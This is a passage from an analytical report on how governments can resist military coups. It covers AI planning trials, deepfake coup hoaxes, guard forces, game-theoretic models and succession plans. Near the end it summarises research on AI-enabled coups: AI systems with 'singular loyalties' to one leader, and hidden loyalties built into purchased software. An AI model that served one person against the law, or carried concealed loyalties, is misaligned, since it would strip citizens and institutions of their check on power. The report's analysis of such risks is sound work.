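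But the officers in those scenarios are made up. Eliahu Niewood, who directs studies and analysis for the US Department of the Air Force, told an audience in November 2026 that the fog of war, even on one's own side, "is not something we really know how to incorporate". *How AI Will Change the Way the Air Force Does Wargames* (Losey, 2026) reports that he suggested AI personas of commanders might help. In a coup, most of the uncertainty is about one's own side. The duty staff could practise with a persona of a wavering colonel, but it would not predict what the real colonel will do.

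After each exercise, a model can compare what people did with what the plan called for and propose changes. If the model is connected to personnel records, it can also update the plan when an officer changes jobs.

### Trials in military staffs

The best-documented trials are the US Air Force's DASH experiments, short for Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming. In each, software teams spend about two weeks building tools for battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons during a fight. According to ExecutiveGov, battle managers worked through a combat scenario with their existing tools, then a similar one with the new tools. Because they used the new tools second, practice could explain some of any improvement.

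The Air Force said AI made planning seven times faster without adding mistakes in the first experiment, in the summer of 2025. The second, that July, involved matching weapons to targets. According to the U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), six companies and one military team took part, and their tools were about as accurate as people. Two of the companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour.

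Major General Robert Claude gave reporters a less flattering account. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) quotes him as saying that the tools generated ten courses of action (plans for who does what, and in what order) in about eight seconds, while human staff took about 16 minutes to produce three. He also said that some of the AI's plans would not have worked. The errors were subtle, such as choosing the wrong sensor for the weather. The official account mentions one case where 70 per cent of the recommendations were valid and a single adjustment would have raised the share above 90. At 70 per cent, 300 options for one problem would include 90 bad ones that someone would have to find.

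The third experiment has the most impressive figures. *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the Air Force's own account by Henley, describes seven teams working with American, Canadian and British operators on complete courses of action. People took around 19 minutes to produce options, 48 per cent of which were viable. The tools took less than a minute, and 97 per cent of the best tool's options were viable.

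| Trial | Task | People alone | AI tools, or people using them |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 2, July 2025 | Matching weapons to targets | 3 plans in about 16 minutes | 10 plans in about 8 seconds, some unworkable |
| DASH 3, 2025 | Complete courses of action | About 19 minutes; 48% viable | Under a minute; best tool 97% viable |
| MASH, May 2026 | Three linked tasks | 1 tasking in 50 to 60 minutes | 5 or 6 taskings in that time, by one officer's account |

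The 97 per cent is the score of the best of several tools, and Henley gives no figure for the rest. Breaking Defense (2026) says only that "at least one" made fewer errors than the humans. Using the best score makes the technology look slightly better than it is. If seven tools each got 80 per cent of their plans right on average, and judges scored 30 plans from each, the top tool would score about 90 per cent through luck. Luck of that size can't explain a gap between 97 and 48 per cent, so the best tool very probably did beat the crews at this task. However, the simulation did not fully include weather, which was Claude's example of what had gone wrong in the second trial. Staff entered airfield closures and delays by hand.

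In May 2026 the Air Force linked three kinds of tool in an exercise called MASH. One identified what was out there, another matched it with available forces, and the last generated courses of action. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026) reports large gains in speed, but the analysis was unfinished, and the figure in the table comes from one captain's experience. Henley, in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, describes a move towards ambiguous problems with no perfect answer, including rules of engagement that change mid-exercise. Such problems are closer to a political crisis, but her account gives no accuracy figures.

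None of these trials tested whether people would carry out the plan. A course of action was viable if the aircraft had the fuel and range and would arrive in the right order. Planners in Las Vegas did not have to judge whether the bomber squadron would change sides. A counter-coup plan can meet the Air Force's standard and still fail because one brigade commander doesn't answer the phone. Saving 18 minutes on planning also matters less if a commander then takes two hours to decide what to do.

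### A test closer to the job

*MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 AI models on a task closer to what a counter-coup staff does. For each of ten invented crises, the models received ten to twelve documents with deliberate gaps and contradictions. They had to write a brief for mission analysis, the stage of US military planning in which a staff defines the problem before anyone proposes a solution. Planning experts had written 1,257 requirements for the briefs, such as naming a certain risk or not treating a rumour as confirmed.

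The best model got 62 per cent of the items right. Across the main group of 16 models, briefs included 58 per cent of the required points when a single document contained the answer, 49 per cent when the model had to combine several facts, and 33 per cent when it had to infer a judgement that appeared nowhere in the documents. Six in ten failures were omissions, which are hard to notice in a fluent document. In one crisis, the papers listed seven partner governments, but the model's brief replaced their names with "willing regional partners". A counter-coup plan with that omission would leave officials without the names of the governments they needed to contact.

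Models were weakest in the areas that would supply the triggers in a counter-coup plan. They met 38 per cent of the requirements on decision points and 31 per cent of those on what the commander needs to know before deciding. They also often stated uncertain reports as facts. When listing what they took as known in a brief, they made the mistakes experts had flagged in 44 per cent of the cases where they could have. Early reports during a coup are often wrong, so staff should be especially careful with a model's summary of them.

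Any government that buys a commercial model should worry about its content filter. The filter on Claude Fable 5.1 cut off every brief the model wrote for one crisis and four of its five briefs for another. A plan about mutinous troops and the arrest of generals could easily set off a similar filter. Staff who discover this in a rehearsal can arrange an alternative, but discovering it during a coup attempt would be a disaster.

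No human team wrote a brief for comparison, which would take a week or more, so the 62 per cent doesn't show that AI is worse than a human staff. The models had a limit of 3,000 words and scored higher without it. They also worked from a single request, while a real staff would ask follow-up questions. An AI model graded the briefs. It agreed with the majority of four human planners 78 per cent of the time, excluding items on which they were evenly split, and the planners disagreed with one another fairly often. The pattern of strengths and weaknesses is probably more reliable than the exact scores. It suggests that AI should write the first draft of the contact lists and legal sections, and that people should decide the triggers.

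### Why governments might gain more

A defence ministry can rehearse its response to a coup more thoroughly than plotters can rehearse the coup. It can put a hundred people in a hall, tell them the president is missing and see who phones whom, using the real duty roster and telephone numbers. It can also pay a constitutional lawyer, a broadcasting engineer and a mobile network specialist to find fault with the plan. Plotters can do very little of this, because every extra person in a rehearsal might inform on them, and a practice run with real vehicles would look like a coup and could expose the plot.

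Governments can also study their failures in public. *Administrative Order No. 146* (Supreme Court E-Library, 1989) shows that President Aquino created a commission during the December 1989 coup attempt to investigate the rebellion and the part that officers, officials and private citizens had played in it. Such a commission can question hundreds of witnesses. Plotters have less chance to study a failed attempt because they are usually in prison or abroad afterward.

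AI would add to this advantage, because a model is most useful when it has accurate information and someone can check its output against what happens. A ministry can give it the log of last week's exercise, get a revised plan by morning and test it the following week. Plotters with the same model would test their plan against guesses about what the duty officer will do.

This is a good argument, but it applies to governments that rehearse, and many don't. Even a rich government can be slow to adopt AI tools. The US Air Force built its DASH tools on unclassified systems and, as of the 2026 account, had not yet moved them to classified networks. Tucker (2026), in *Will airmen trust AI?*, says that getting leaders and operators comfortable with AI agents will take new doctrine, training and permissions. *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (2026) finds little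 research on how to fit AI into the planning procedures that armies already use. Smaller states can license a commercial model, as the Belfer Center points out, and may do so faster than the Pentagon, but they would still need orderly records to give it. A plotter can use AI on a laptop without waiting for government procurement.

Plans also go out of date quickly. If officers hold a post for two years and change jobs at staggered times, about one in 24 moves each month. A list of ten named officers then has a 65 per cent chance of being fully correct after one month, and less than a 6 per cent chance after six. AI can correct most of these outdated entries, but only if it can read the personnel system. This may be the cheapest improvement available to any government.

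A response plan can also fail because leaders and officials don't follow it. On the afternoon of 15 July 2016, an army officer told Turkey's intelligence agency that something was about to happen. The agency's head went to see the military high command, but President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan later said he first heard of trouble from his brother-in-law. Software would have helped only if it could alert the president directly, and few intelligence chiefs would allow that.

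In February 1986 Ferdinand Marcos learned of a plot against him and ordered arrests. FVR Legacy's *Ramos Pivots Towards EDSA*, on a site devoted to Ramos's memory, describes how Ramos and the defence minister escaped, called a press conference and withdrew their support from the government. Crowds came out to protect them, and Marcos fled within days. His discovery of the plot had pushed its leaders to appeal openly for support, which worked far better than their original plan probably would have.

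Plotters also choose when to act. Philippine intelligence agents learned of a "blitzkrieg attack" planned for June 1987, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Aquino Report Cites Plot to Kill Americans, Raid CIA*, but the plotters postponed it and struck in late August. A staff can't stay on full alert for ten weeks. Software can help by monitoring throughout, but the people who have to act on its warnings will get tired of them.

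Plotters can easily lose their choice of moment, however. The Turkish plotters planned to start at three in the morning. Fearing that the authorities had found them out, they began on Friday evening instead, when the streets of Istanbul were full and people could watch the news. Good detection and a good response plan therefore reinforce each other, because plotters who suspect a leak may have to move at a bad time, against a staff that has practised its response.

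### Being believed in the first hours

Singh argues that commanders back the side they expect other commanders to back, so the first claim they hear and believe can decide the outcome. Spain in 1981 is the clearest example of a government convincing commanders first, even though few of its leaders could still act.

The plotters told fellow officers that King Juan Carlos supported them. While Lieutenant Colonel Antonio Tejero held the parliament in Madrid, General Jaime Milans del Bosch sent tanks into the streets of Valencia. The Brunete armoured division, based near the capital, was preparing to move. Its commander, General José Juste, had heard that General Alfonso Armada was at the palace with the king, which would have meant that the king approved. Juste telephoned the palace and asked for Armada, and the king's secretary replied that Armada was not there and that nobody was expecting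 him. Juste then helped stop his division.

The king spent the evening telephoning the regional commanders. Soldiers had occupied the state broadcaster, and a camera crew could reach the palace only after the soldiers left. At about a quarter past one in the morning, nearly seven hours after Tejero burst in, the king appeared on television in uniform and ordered the army to uphold the constitution. By then he had spoken to the most important commanders, and the broadcast carried his order to everyone else. Milans withdrew his tanks before dawn, and Tejero surrendered around midday.

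In Turkey the race was much faster. The plotters forced a presenter on the state channel, TRT, to read their statement shortly after midnight. Within about half an hour Erdoğan was on CNN Türk, a private channel, speaking by video call on a phone that the presenter held up to the camera. He asked people to go out into the streets, and many did. The prime minister had called a television station about an hour earlier, and the general commanding the First Army in Istanbul went on air to say that only a small group was involved. The plotters later sent soldiers to CNN Türk, but by then the government had broadcast its message on several channels. About 250 people died that night, not counting the plotters.

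These cases favour a plan with several speakers and several routes to the public. The cases also depended on viewers accepting a face and a voice as proof. In 2016 a shaky live call was convincing evidence that the president was alive and free, but software can now imitate his face and voice in real time.

A rough calculation shows how much convincing fakes could weaken a president's televised appearance as evidence that he is free. Suppose a commander thinks it equally likely that the president has been overthrown or is still free, and then sees him speaking on television. Suppose also that a free president would manage to appear nine times in ten. If plotters who had overthrown him could fake the appearance one time in twenty, the odds that he is free rise from even to 18 to 1. If they could fake it half the time, the odds rise to less than 2 to 1, and the commander may prefer to wait.

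### False reports of coups

On 9 December 2025, a 17-year-old in Burkina Faso posted an AI-made video of a news bulletin about a coup in France led by an unnamed colonel. The broadcaster in the video, "Live 24", does not exist (Abo Marq, *France's Macron Upset With Facebook*, 2025). The boy wanted advertising money and earned seven euros. The video had more than 12 million views according to *Burkinabe teen behind viral French 'coup' video has no regrets* (2025), an AFP news agency report published by Arab News, and more than 16 million according to Nichol's *African leader fooled by fake report of French 'coup'*.

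An African head of state believed the video and wrote to President Emmanuel Macron on Facebook's messaging service to ask what was going on, according to heise online's *Fake news about coup*. Macron's staff asked Facebook to remove the video, but the company declined, saying that it broke no rules. The video was still up a week after the boy posted it, and came down only when he deleted it after French journalists contacted him.

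Cruder fakes also circulate. In July 2026 the fact-checking organisation Africa Check debunked a screenshot in which Uganda's military chief, Muhoozi Kainerugaba, seemed to announce on X that he had overthrown his father, President Yoweri Museveni. Africa Check found no trace of the post on Kainerugaba's verified account, according to allAfrica's *Uganda* (2026). allAfrica's *Nigeria* (2026) reported that a month earlier, Nigeria's defence headquarters had disowned a video that misrepresented the chief of defence staff. The video didn't announce a coup, but it came while officers were facing a court-martial over the alleged plot against Tinubu.

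None of these fakes is known to have led any soldier to act. The French video fooled people far from Paris, but people in the city could see that no coup was happening. A fake would be more dangerous during a real attempt in a country where coups are common, when people would have to believe it for only an hour. This fear is reasonable, but no coup so far offers good evidence for it.

There is better evidence that doubt about a genuine video can hurt a government. At the end of 2018, Gabon's president, Ali Bongo, had been ill abroad for weeks, and his office released a video of his New Year address to show that he was well. He looked strange enough in it that many people suspected a deepfake, though nobody has shown that it was one. A week later, soldiers seized the national radio station and said the address had strengthened their doubts about his fitness to rule. Their coup failed within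 hours.

### What verified channels can and cannot fix

A government can attach a digital signature to its orders and statements, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce and that anyone with the matching public key can check. If the secret key is safe, even a forger who imitates the president's voice perfectly can't produce the president's signature. In the commander's calculation, a signature or a call back to a trusted number lowers the chance of a successful fake and returns the odds to roughly 18 to 1.

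This works best inside the armed forces, where a few dozen commanders can receive the keys in advance and practise using them. It works less well for the public. Macron had a verified account on every major platform, but millions of people still watched the video. Verification helps people who check, such as journalists, embassies and fact-checkers. In the Ugandan case, checking the real account was enough. A plan should therefore give the main newsrooms a direct phone number for someone who can confirm or deny a report at any hour.

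A signature also can't show that the person who signed is free, or has the right to give the order. In Turkey the plotters held the General Staff's headquarters and used the army's own message system to send units an illegal martial-law directive. They had captured the chief of the General Staff, Hulusi Akar, who testified that they pressed him to sign and read out their declaration and that he refused. If he had given in, the declaration would have passed every technical check. Requiring signatures from two people in different buildings would make such an order harder to fake, and so would a discreet signal that the signer is under duress. But each added signer is another person plotters could capture to block a lawful order.

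Commanders who have learned to trust only signed messages may also conclude from silence that the government has fallen. If the network fails, or the only official with a key is on an aeroplane, the silence could persuade waverers to join the coup. The plan needs a fallback that commanders already know, and it may have to be as old-fashioned as Juste's telephone call, which relied on a number he trusted and a question the plotters hadn't prepared for.

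## Guards, rival forces and autonomous weapons

A president can send a verified order only if he is alive, free and able to reach a working telephone. In the first hours of a coup, that usually depends on a presidential guard or another force outside the army's chain of command. Research suggests that such forces make coups more likely to fail, but they also anger the army, and sometimes a guard overthrows the leader it protects. Autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person approving each one, seem to offer a solution because a leader could use them without having to persuade soldiers to fight.

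### How a protective force works

A guard's simplest task is to keep plotters away from the leader. Handbooks on coups treat capturing the leader as a main goal. Matthews (2025), in *If You'll Be My Bodyguard*, examined 387 coup attempts between 1950 and 2017 and found that they were significantly more likely to succeed when the plotters did so. Capture was less likely if the regime had already created a presidential guard that stayed close to the leader and did not answer to the regular army.

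Some of the link between capturing a president and a coup's success may exist because a president is easier to capture once his protectors have seen that the coup is winning and gone home. The result for guards is also an average, and there are exceptions. In July 2023, the commander of Niger's presidential guard, General Abdourahamane Tchiani, used it to take President Mohamed Bazoum prisoner.

Guards also hold buildings. The men who attacked Niger's government in August 2026 targeted the palace, the national television station and the airport. Yvan Guichaoua of the Bonn International Centre for Conflict Studies, interviewed in allAfrica's *Niger Coup Attempt* (2026), calls this the classic pattern of coups. Guards who hold the television station keep the plotters off the air, and holding the palace lets undecided commanders see that the government is still there.

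A protective force also gives some soldiers a reason to resist a coup. On Singh's account, officers want to end up on the same side as other officers, so many will join a coup they dislike once it seems to be winning. But new rulers would probably disband a rival force, because the ousted leader might use it to return to power. Its commander may therefore prefer to fight even when he expects the rest of the army to join the coup, and plotters who know this can't count on a bloodless victory.

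### What De Bruin found

The main study of rival forces is by Erica De Bruin, a political scientist at Hamilton College. She used more than 2,200 sources, including government documents and the memoirs of coup participants, to record the security forces of 110 countries over fifty years (De Bruin 2021, *6+1 Questions*). She noted who supervised each force, who served in it, what equipment it had and where it was, which let her identify the forces that could stop a coup. Many earlier studies had looked mainly at rulers who set up rival forces and survived, which makes it hard to tell whether those forces saved them.

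De Bruin's *Preventing Coups d'état* (2018) combined these data with 16 case studies and found that coups are less likely to succeed against rulers who counterbalance, but that these rulers don't face fewer attempts. Creating a new security force raises the odds of an attempt in the following year.

Rival forces could make a coup harder to organise, because their commanders rarely meet army officers and a meeting would look suspicious. They could also resist once a coup has begun. According to The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d'État*, a review of De Bruin's 2020 book, 12 of the 16 coups in the case studies failed, and resistance mattered much more than difficulty in organising. The army's strength was only weakly linked to whether coups succeeded and to whether rulers counterbalanced it with rival forces, so it probably doesn't explain her results.

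These findings don't fit the simplest version of Capozza's argument, in which a stronger defence makes coup attempts rarer but doesn't change their success rate. Resentment could explain the discrepancy. In Capozza's argument, officers with as much to gain as to lose wait for an even chance of success. If losing money and status to a new guard makes them want the government gone twice as badly, they will attempt coups with a one-in-three chance, which they would once have thought too risky. They might also misjudge how many guardsmen will fight.

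The coup risk from creating a new force seems to depend on the kind of force. De Bruin compared four leaders who created new forces in the 1960s and early 1970s. The two who succeeded, in Sierra Leone and Cuba, created paramilitary police. Ghana's leader built up a presidential guard and Mali's a popular militia, and soldiers overthrew both men. In her wider data, new militias and new intelligence services raise the risk of a coup attempt in the following year, while new presidential guards and militarised police forces have no statistically significant effect. Ghana may therefore not be typical of countries that create presidential guards.

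Cause and effect are hard to separate here, as they are with purges. A leader may set up a new force because of rumours of a coup, and the coup may then come anyway. De Bruin argues that new forces provoke coup attempts, but accepts that her data can't rule out this explanation.

Other researchers disagree about whether counterbalancing deters coups. Powell's *Determinants of the Attempting and Outcome of Coups d'état* (2012), which covers the world from 1961 to 2000, finds that counterbalancing discourages coups, as does giving the army more resources. A reviewer of De Bruin's book for the Peace Research Institute Oslo was unimpressed by counterbalancing as prevention after researching it separately, but wanted to see how the results change with different measures of it. Until someone makes that comparison, it is safer to say that rival forces help defeat coups than that they deter them.

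Even if De Bruin is right about both effects, a new force can be worth having. Suppose a leader faces a 4 per cent chance of a coup attempt each year and half of all attempts succeed, so his yearly risk of losing power is 2 per cent. A new guard cuts the success rate to 35 per cent but raises the chance of an attempt to 6 per cent in its first year. His risk rises to 2.1 per cent that year, then falls to 1.4 per cent once the chance of an attempt returns to 4 per cent. These figures are invented, but they show why a leader who expects a decade in office might accept a slightly riskier first year.

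### When a failed coup becomes a war

Most coups end quickly because officers usually avoid fighting each other. A force that expects the new rulers to disband it has less reason to hold back. De Bruin found that coup attempts seldom lead to civil war, but that an armed rival force makes it more likely. She contrasts the bloodless 1963 coup in the Dominican Republic with the 1965 coup there, which grew into a civil war.

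Powell (2017) found a similar danger in authoritarian regimes between 1971 and 2011. Heavy coup-proofing was associated with a considerably higher likelihood of civil war when the risk of a coup was high, but made no difference when that risk was low. One plausible reason is that a leader who fears his army doesn't dare send a large force against rebels.

A leader may prefer civil war to prison, but a coup that fails slowly could be much worse for everyone else in the country than one that succeeds quickly.

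### The guardianship dilemma

The guardianship dilemma applies to a whole army as much as to a palace guard. *The Guardianship Dilemma* (McMahon and Slantchev, 2015) argues against the usual conclusion that a government facing powerful enemies has to build a powerful army and accept a higher risk of a coup, because that conclusion leaves out what happens to the general after he takes power.

Their model has a ruler, a general and an enemy outside the government, who can be foreign or domestic. The ruler picks a general and decides what resources to give him. The general then stays loyal or attempts a coup. Afterwards, whoever is in power faces the enemy.

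Let *s* be the strength of the general's force, meaning its resources multiplied by his competence. The ruler's own defences have strength 1 and the enemy has strength *T*. Each side's chance of winning a fight is its share of the combined strength, so the general beats the ruler with probability *s*/(*s* + 1) and the enemy with probability *s*/(*s* + *T*). Holding power is worth 1 to him, and death or prison is worth 0. Serving the present ruler is worth *b*, which is higher for generals from privileged groups. A coup costs him *c* even if it succeeds. He stays loyal when

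*b* × *s*/(*s* + *T*) ≥ *s*/(*s* + 1) × *s*/(*s* + *T*) − *c*

which is the same as

*T* ≥ (*s*/*c*) × [*s*/(*s* + 1) − (*b* + *c*)].

A strong enough enemy therefore keeps the general loyal. Take a force of strength 4, with *b* at 0.4 and *c* at 0.1. Against an enemy of strength 2, loyalty is worth 0.27 to the general and a coup 0.43, so he attempts the coup. Against an enemy of strength 16, loyalty is worth 0.08 and a coup 0.06, so he stays loyal, because he would bear the full losses of a coup for a prize that the enemy would probably take from him.

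In this model, a ruler who knows the enemy's strength can always prevent a coup. She can choose a general from a more privileged group. The general in this example would stay loyal against any enemy if *b* were 0.7. She can also keep him loyal by cutting his force to strength 1, but this lowers his chance of beating the weaker enemy from two in three to one in three. She never gains by choosing an incompetent general, because a competent one with fewer resources fights just as well and costs less.

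But real armies do stage coups, so McMahon and Slantchev add uncertainty to their model. Suppose the general knows whether the enemy's strength is 2 or 16 and the ruler doesn't. If she gives him a force of 4, he will attempt a coup when the enemy is weak. If she gives him a force of 1, he will stay loyal, but he would beat the strong enemy only about 6 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent with the larger force. On this view, the danger comes from the ruler's ignorance of the threat and shrinks as her information approaches the army's.

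A civilian staff with good AI software could compare the army's account of an insurgency with satellite images, local news and casualty records, and catch a general who exaggerates the enemy to get a bigger budget. This check would work less well if the army wrote most of the records.

Paine (2022) argues in *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma* that an army can also be disloyal by standing aside and letting an uprising or rebellion win. Ramos did something like this in the Philippines in 1986. McMahon and Slantchev assume that a general whose side loses to the enemy ends up with nothing. Paine points out that a competent army often survives a change of regime intact because the new rulers need soldiers too, which gives it little reason to save the old ruler.

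Adding this option to the example changes the result. The third row below assumes that the new rulers would let the general keep a tenth of what supreme power is worth.

| The general's choice | Value against a weak enemy (2) | Value against a strong enemy (16) |
|---|---|---|
| Stay loyal | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Attempt a coup | 0.43 | 0.06 |
| Stand aside and keep 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

A strong enemy no longer makes the general loyal. He would fight for the ruler only if the rebels meant to destroy him too, because then he would gain nothing by standing aside. Paine's *Crafting the Dictator's Military* describes a choice between a personally loyal army and a professional one that represses outsiders more efficiently. Paine likewise concludes that a competent army is loyal only when a radical movement threatens the whole elite, so rulers have good reason to choose competence only in narrow circumstances.

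In both models, the army is a single decision-maker, usually a general. That is a big simplification for a continent where captains and front-line soldiers also start coups.

### Foreign protectors in Niger and Benin

In August 2026, a grave threat from jihadist insurgents seems to have led some of the Niger junta's soldiers to mutiny, although in McMahon and Slantchev's model such a threat should keep soldiers loyal. According to ABC News, insurgents had reportedly killed at least 18 soldiers in the Dosso region about a week before the mutiny, and many of the mutineers had been fighting them. Guichaoua mentions a theory that these men felt more exposed to danger than other, more privileged parts of the army, which would mean that their *b* in the model was very low.

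The shooting began around midnight on Friday 28 August at Niamey's airport, which contains an air base and the local headquarters of Africa Corps, a force run by Russia's defence ministry. The mutineers took other soldiers hostage and held the base for hours. They outnumbered the presidential guardsmen sent against them. Africa Corps, which has an estimated 200 to 300 personnel in Niger, then supported the guardsmen on the ground and from the air, and reportedly used exploding drones to make some mutineers surrender.

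That night, the well-equipped presidential guard won a battle at the palace. At the television station, Guichaoua says, it was unclear who was defending the building, and people spent the day wondering which side another unit, the Republican Guard, would take. This uncertainty is much closer to Singh's coordination game than the palace battle was. The government called the events a "spontaneous outburst", but Guichaoua thinks the choice of targets points to a coup.

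Foreign troops are useful in such a crisis because they have little reason to wait and see who is winning. A Russian soldier has no old classmates among the mutineers and no career in Niger's army to protect. But his government decides whether he fights. allAfrica's *Russia Helped Foil Coup in Niger* (2026) quotes the Russian ambassador as saying that Niger asked for the help. *Niger Retakes Military Base After Failed Coup Attempt* (2026), a summary of a *Financial Times* report, says that Algeria also sent four fighter jets at Niger's request, while Italian troops in the city took no part.

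Analysts expect the junta to depend more on Russia. Tchiani would find it hard to refuse a base or a mining contract to the country that saved him, and he can't be sure it would save him again. The soldiers' complaint remains, because Africa Corps mainly protects the junta and a few hundred Russians at the airport do little for a garrison in Dosso.

Benin's case better supports the idea of foreign protection. On 7 December 2025, soldiers led by Lieutenant Colonel Pascal Tigri announced on state television that they had removed President Patrice Talon. Loyal troops held out, and Benin asked Nigeria for help. Nigeria's presidency said Nigerian jets helped drive the plotters from the television station and a military camp, and that Nigeria then sent ground troops. ECOWAS, the West African regional bloc, ordered a standby force to deploy, and France provided surveillance and logistical support.

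Talon probably owed his helpers less than Tchiani did. He was an elected president due to leave office within months, and ECOWAS has published rules against coups, so it was defending the presidency as much as Talon himself. Several countries helped, so he was not indebted to any one of them alone. Such help is unreliable, though. In 2023 ECOWAS threatened to use force to restore Bazoum but never did. It may have acted for Talon because he was still free and had troops fighting for him when he asked.

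### Better placement and readiness

AI could help a guard with routine planning. Keeping one position manned day and night takes about five soldiers, once shifts, leave and training are counted, so a guard of 1,500 has about 300 on duty at any time. If a warning gave it time to recall half of the other 1,200, it would have 900. An AI planning tool could maintain the recall lists, find nights when too many officers are on leave, estimate how long reinforcements would need to reach each site, and compare ways of dividing the guard between the palace and the television station.

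A planner who considers only speed and numbers may recommend something politically foolish. Moving the guard's armoured vehicles next to the army's main barracks would shorten the response time, but it might also convince officers there that a purge was coming. De Bruin's finding about new forces makes this a serious worry. A model can list such risks if asked, but the staff would need to know the mood in the barracks to judge how large the risks are.

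All this assumes a loyal guard. With Tchiani in command, a better-prepared guard would have made the 2023 coup easier.

### Forces that need no persuading

Coup-proofing has always relied on people who can change their minds, a problem that autonomous weapons appear to solve. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, a research organisation, warn of AI systems with "singular loyalties", meaning loyalty to one leader over the law or the institution he heads. A leader who could replace soldiers and officials with such systems would no longer need human supporters. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, similarly argues that states have had to keep some of their people's cooperation partly because they need people to serve in their security forces, and that AI could remove that need.

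Both works are mainly about the danger this poses to citizens. The same reasoning implies that a leader with automated forces would be very hard to overthrow.

McMahon and Slantchev's model shows why a ruler might want automated weapons. It fixes the strength of her own defences at 1, and in the example above, a general with a force of 4 attempts a coup when the enemy is weak. If automated weapons raise her defences to 4, the general's chance of beating her falls from 80 to 50 per cent, and he stays loyal whatever the enemy's strength. She can then keep her powerful army without fearing a coup by its general. A human guard of the same strength would also deter him, but she would have to worry that the guard's commander might attempt a coup.

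Autonomous weapons might also deter plotters who would risk a coup against human guards. Guards may go home if they see the coup succeeding, but plotters can't expect that of a weapon programmed to fire. If every officer knows the weapon will fire, a false announcement that the government has fallen also becomes less convincing.

The nearest evidence concerns an older technology, armoured vehicles. *How Mechanization Shapes Coups* (Choulis, Mehrl and colleagues, 2022) compares the number of these vehicles per 100 ground soldiers with coup attempts around the world from 1979 to 2019. Attempts occurred in 155 of 6,153 country-years. The yearly chance of an attempt falls from 3.5 per cent at a low level of mechanisation to 1.8 per cent at a fairly high one (the 75th percentile).

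This is a little surprising, since tanks are useful for surrounding a palace. Choulis and colleagues think that officers are more afraid of starting a fight when both sides have heavy weapons. Tanks also usually have to travel far to reach a city, and are easy to spot on the way. Expensive equipment may also keep soldiers happy, but the link remains after accounting for military spending, which somewhat weakens that explanation without ruling it out.

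Autonomous weapons could affect coups differently from crewed weapons such as tanks. Officers on both sides hold back because they fear killing one another. If the government's forces were mostly machines, plotters would have more to fear, but the government would have fewer of its own soldiers to lose and might fire sooner. Coups could become rarer but bloodier. During the 2016 coup attempt in Turkey, many tanks never left their bases because civilians had blocked the gates. Someone would have had to decide in advance how an autonomous vehicle should respond to those civilians.

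Choulis and colleagues also cite research showing that mechanised armies do worse against insurgents. A government that bought machines to protect itself from its soldiers might therefore lose control of the countryside to insurgents.

### Who still has to agree

Automated forces still need somebody's consent, and this is clearest in a coup. Both sides wear the same uniform and drive the same vehicles, so a rebel column can't be distinguished from reinforcements by appearance. At Niamey's television station on 29 August, people didn't know which side the Republican Guard was on, and some of its members may not have known either. Somebody therefore has to tell the system whom to attack, and that person, like a colonel with a regiment, can choose a side or wait to see who is winning.

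Current systems also need a lot of human work. In the early 2010s the US Air Force said it took 168 people to keep one Predator drone in the air for 24 hours. Small modern drones need far fewer, but people still charge the batteries, load the explosives, repair the radio links and install the software updates. Niger's government got its drones along with Russian operators, so it depended on them to use the drones.

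The strongest part of the argument is that a leader would still depend on the loyalty of fewer people. He might need 50 loyal technicians and officers instead of 1,000 guardsmen, and he could pay those 50 very well and watch them closely. But an engineer with the right access who changed sides might switch off the whole force or turn it against the leader, which would do more damage than a guardsman defecting with his rifle.

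Suppose five people control the system's orders, and each has a 5 per cent chance of joining a plot. If any one of them can change the orders alone, the chance that at least one joins is 23 per cent. If the system requires two of them to act together, the chance that at least two join is about 2 per cent. Splitting control is cheap and probably protects the leader more than any improvement to the weapons would. But the leader then needs two people's agreement in an emergency, and plotters could block him by detaining four of the five. The calculation assumes that the five decide independently, which would be wrong if they all came from one company or family.

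The staff's motives may be a bigger problem than their number. In De Bruin's account, guardsmen fight because a new regime would get rid of them. But a new regime would want to keep the engineers who run an automated force, and would probably offer them higher pay. These engineers resemble the competent army Paine describes, which can expect to survive a change of government and so has little reason to risk anything for the old one. A ruler could choose engineers from his own family or sect, but few of its members may be qualified.

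A small state would probably have to buy the system abroad, so it would depend on a foreign supplier much as it would on a foreign protector. A supplier that controls updates or spare parts can let the force decay by withholding them, and someone could also build hidden loyalties into the software.

Getting an automated force is dangerous too. Officers who see one arriving will know they are about to lose their power to threaten the government, so they may attempt a coup before it works. De Bruin's data on new presidential guards suggest that this need not happen, but no earlier guard threatened to make the rest of the army unnecessary. *Civil-Military Relations in the Aftermath of Coups* (2025) starts from recent research showing that timing is essential to successful coup-proofing. The months after a failed coup might be a good time to build such a force, since the most likely rebels are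 dead or in prison.

Many of these limits could weaken. AI already writes software, and machines may come to do more of the repairs, so the necessary staff could shrink from 50 to a handful. Because of that prospect, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that military AI systems follow the law and that no single person control them. A system that refused unlawful orders would restore some of the restraint that comes from needing soldiers' consent, including against a leader who tried to use it against the constitution. It would also have to recognise an unlawful order during a coup, when two people may each claim to be the lawful commander.

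Automation can remove every human role in a guard force except command. If a system obeys only the president and plotters kill him, it may stop working when the government needs it most, or obey whoever has taken his key. Human guards can turn to the vice-president for orders, but an automated force would need a line of successors in its software before the coup began. A leader who fears his own deputy might not want to include one.

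## Keeping a lawful government in being

Governments have long used written lines of succession to settle who takes over when a leader dies or can't serve. In the United States, the Constitution and a 1947 law put the vice-president first, then the Speaker of the House, the president pro tempore of the Senate and the members of the cabinet. When these officials gather for a presidential address to Congress, one cabinet member stays away so that a single attack can't kill everyone on the list.

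A successor who takes office in an emergency needs staff, working telephones and ministries that can carry out orders, and continuity planning tries to provide them. This could make a coup harder, because someone else would lawfully be in charge if plotters captured the president. But most continuity plans are designed for disasters and attacks, which are very different from coups.

### How the American system works

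The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) writes the main public rules. Its *Federal Continuity Directive* (2024) sets requirements for federal departments and agencies, and its *Continuity Guidance Circular* (2024) offers advice to states, towns, tribes, charities and companies.

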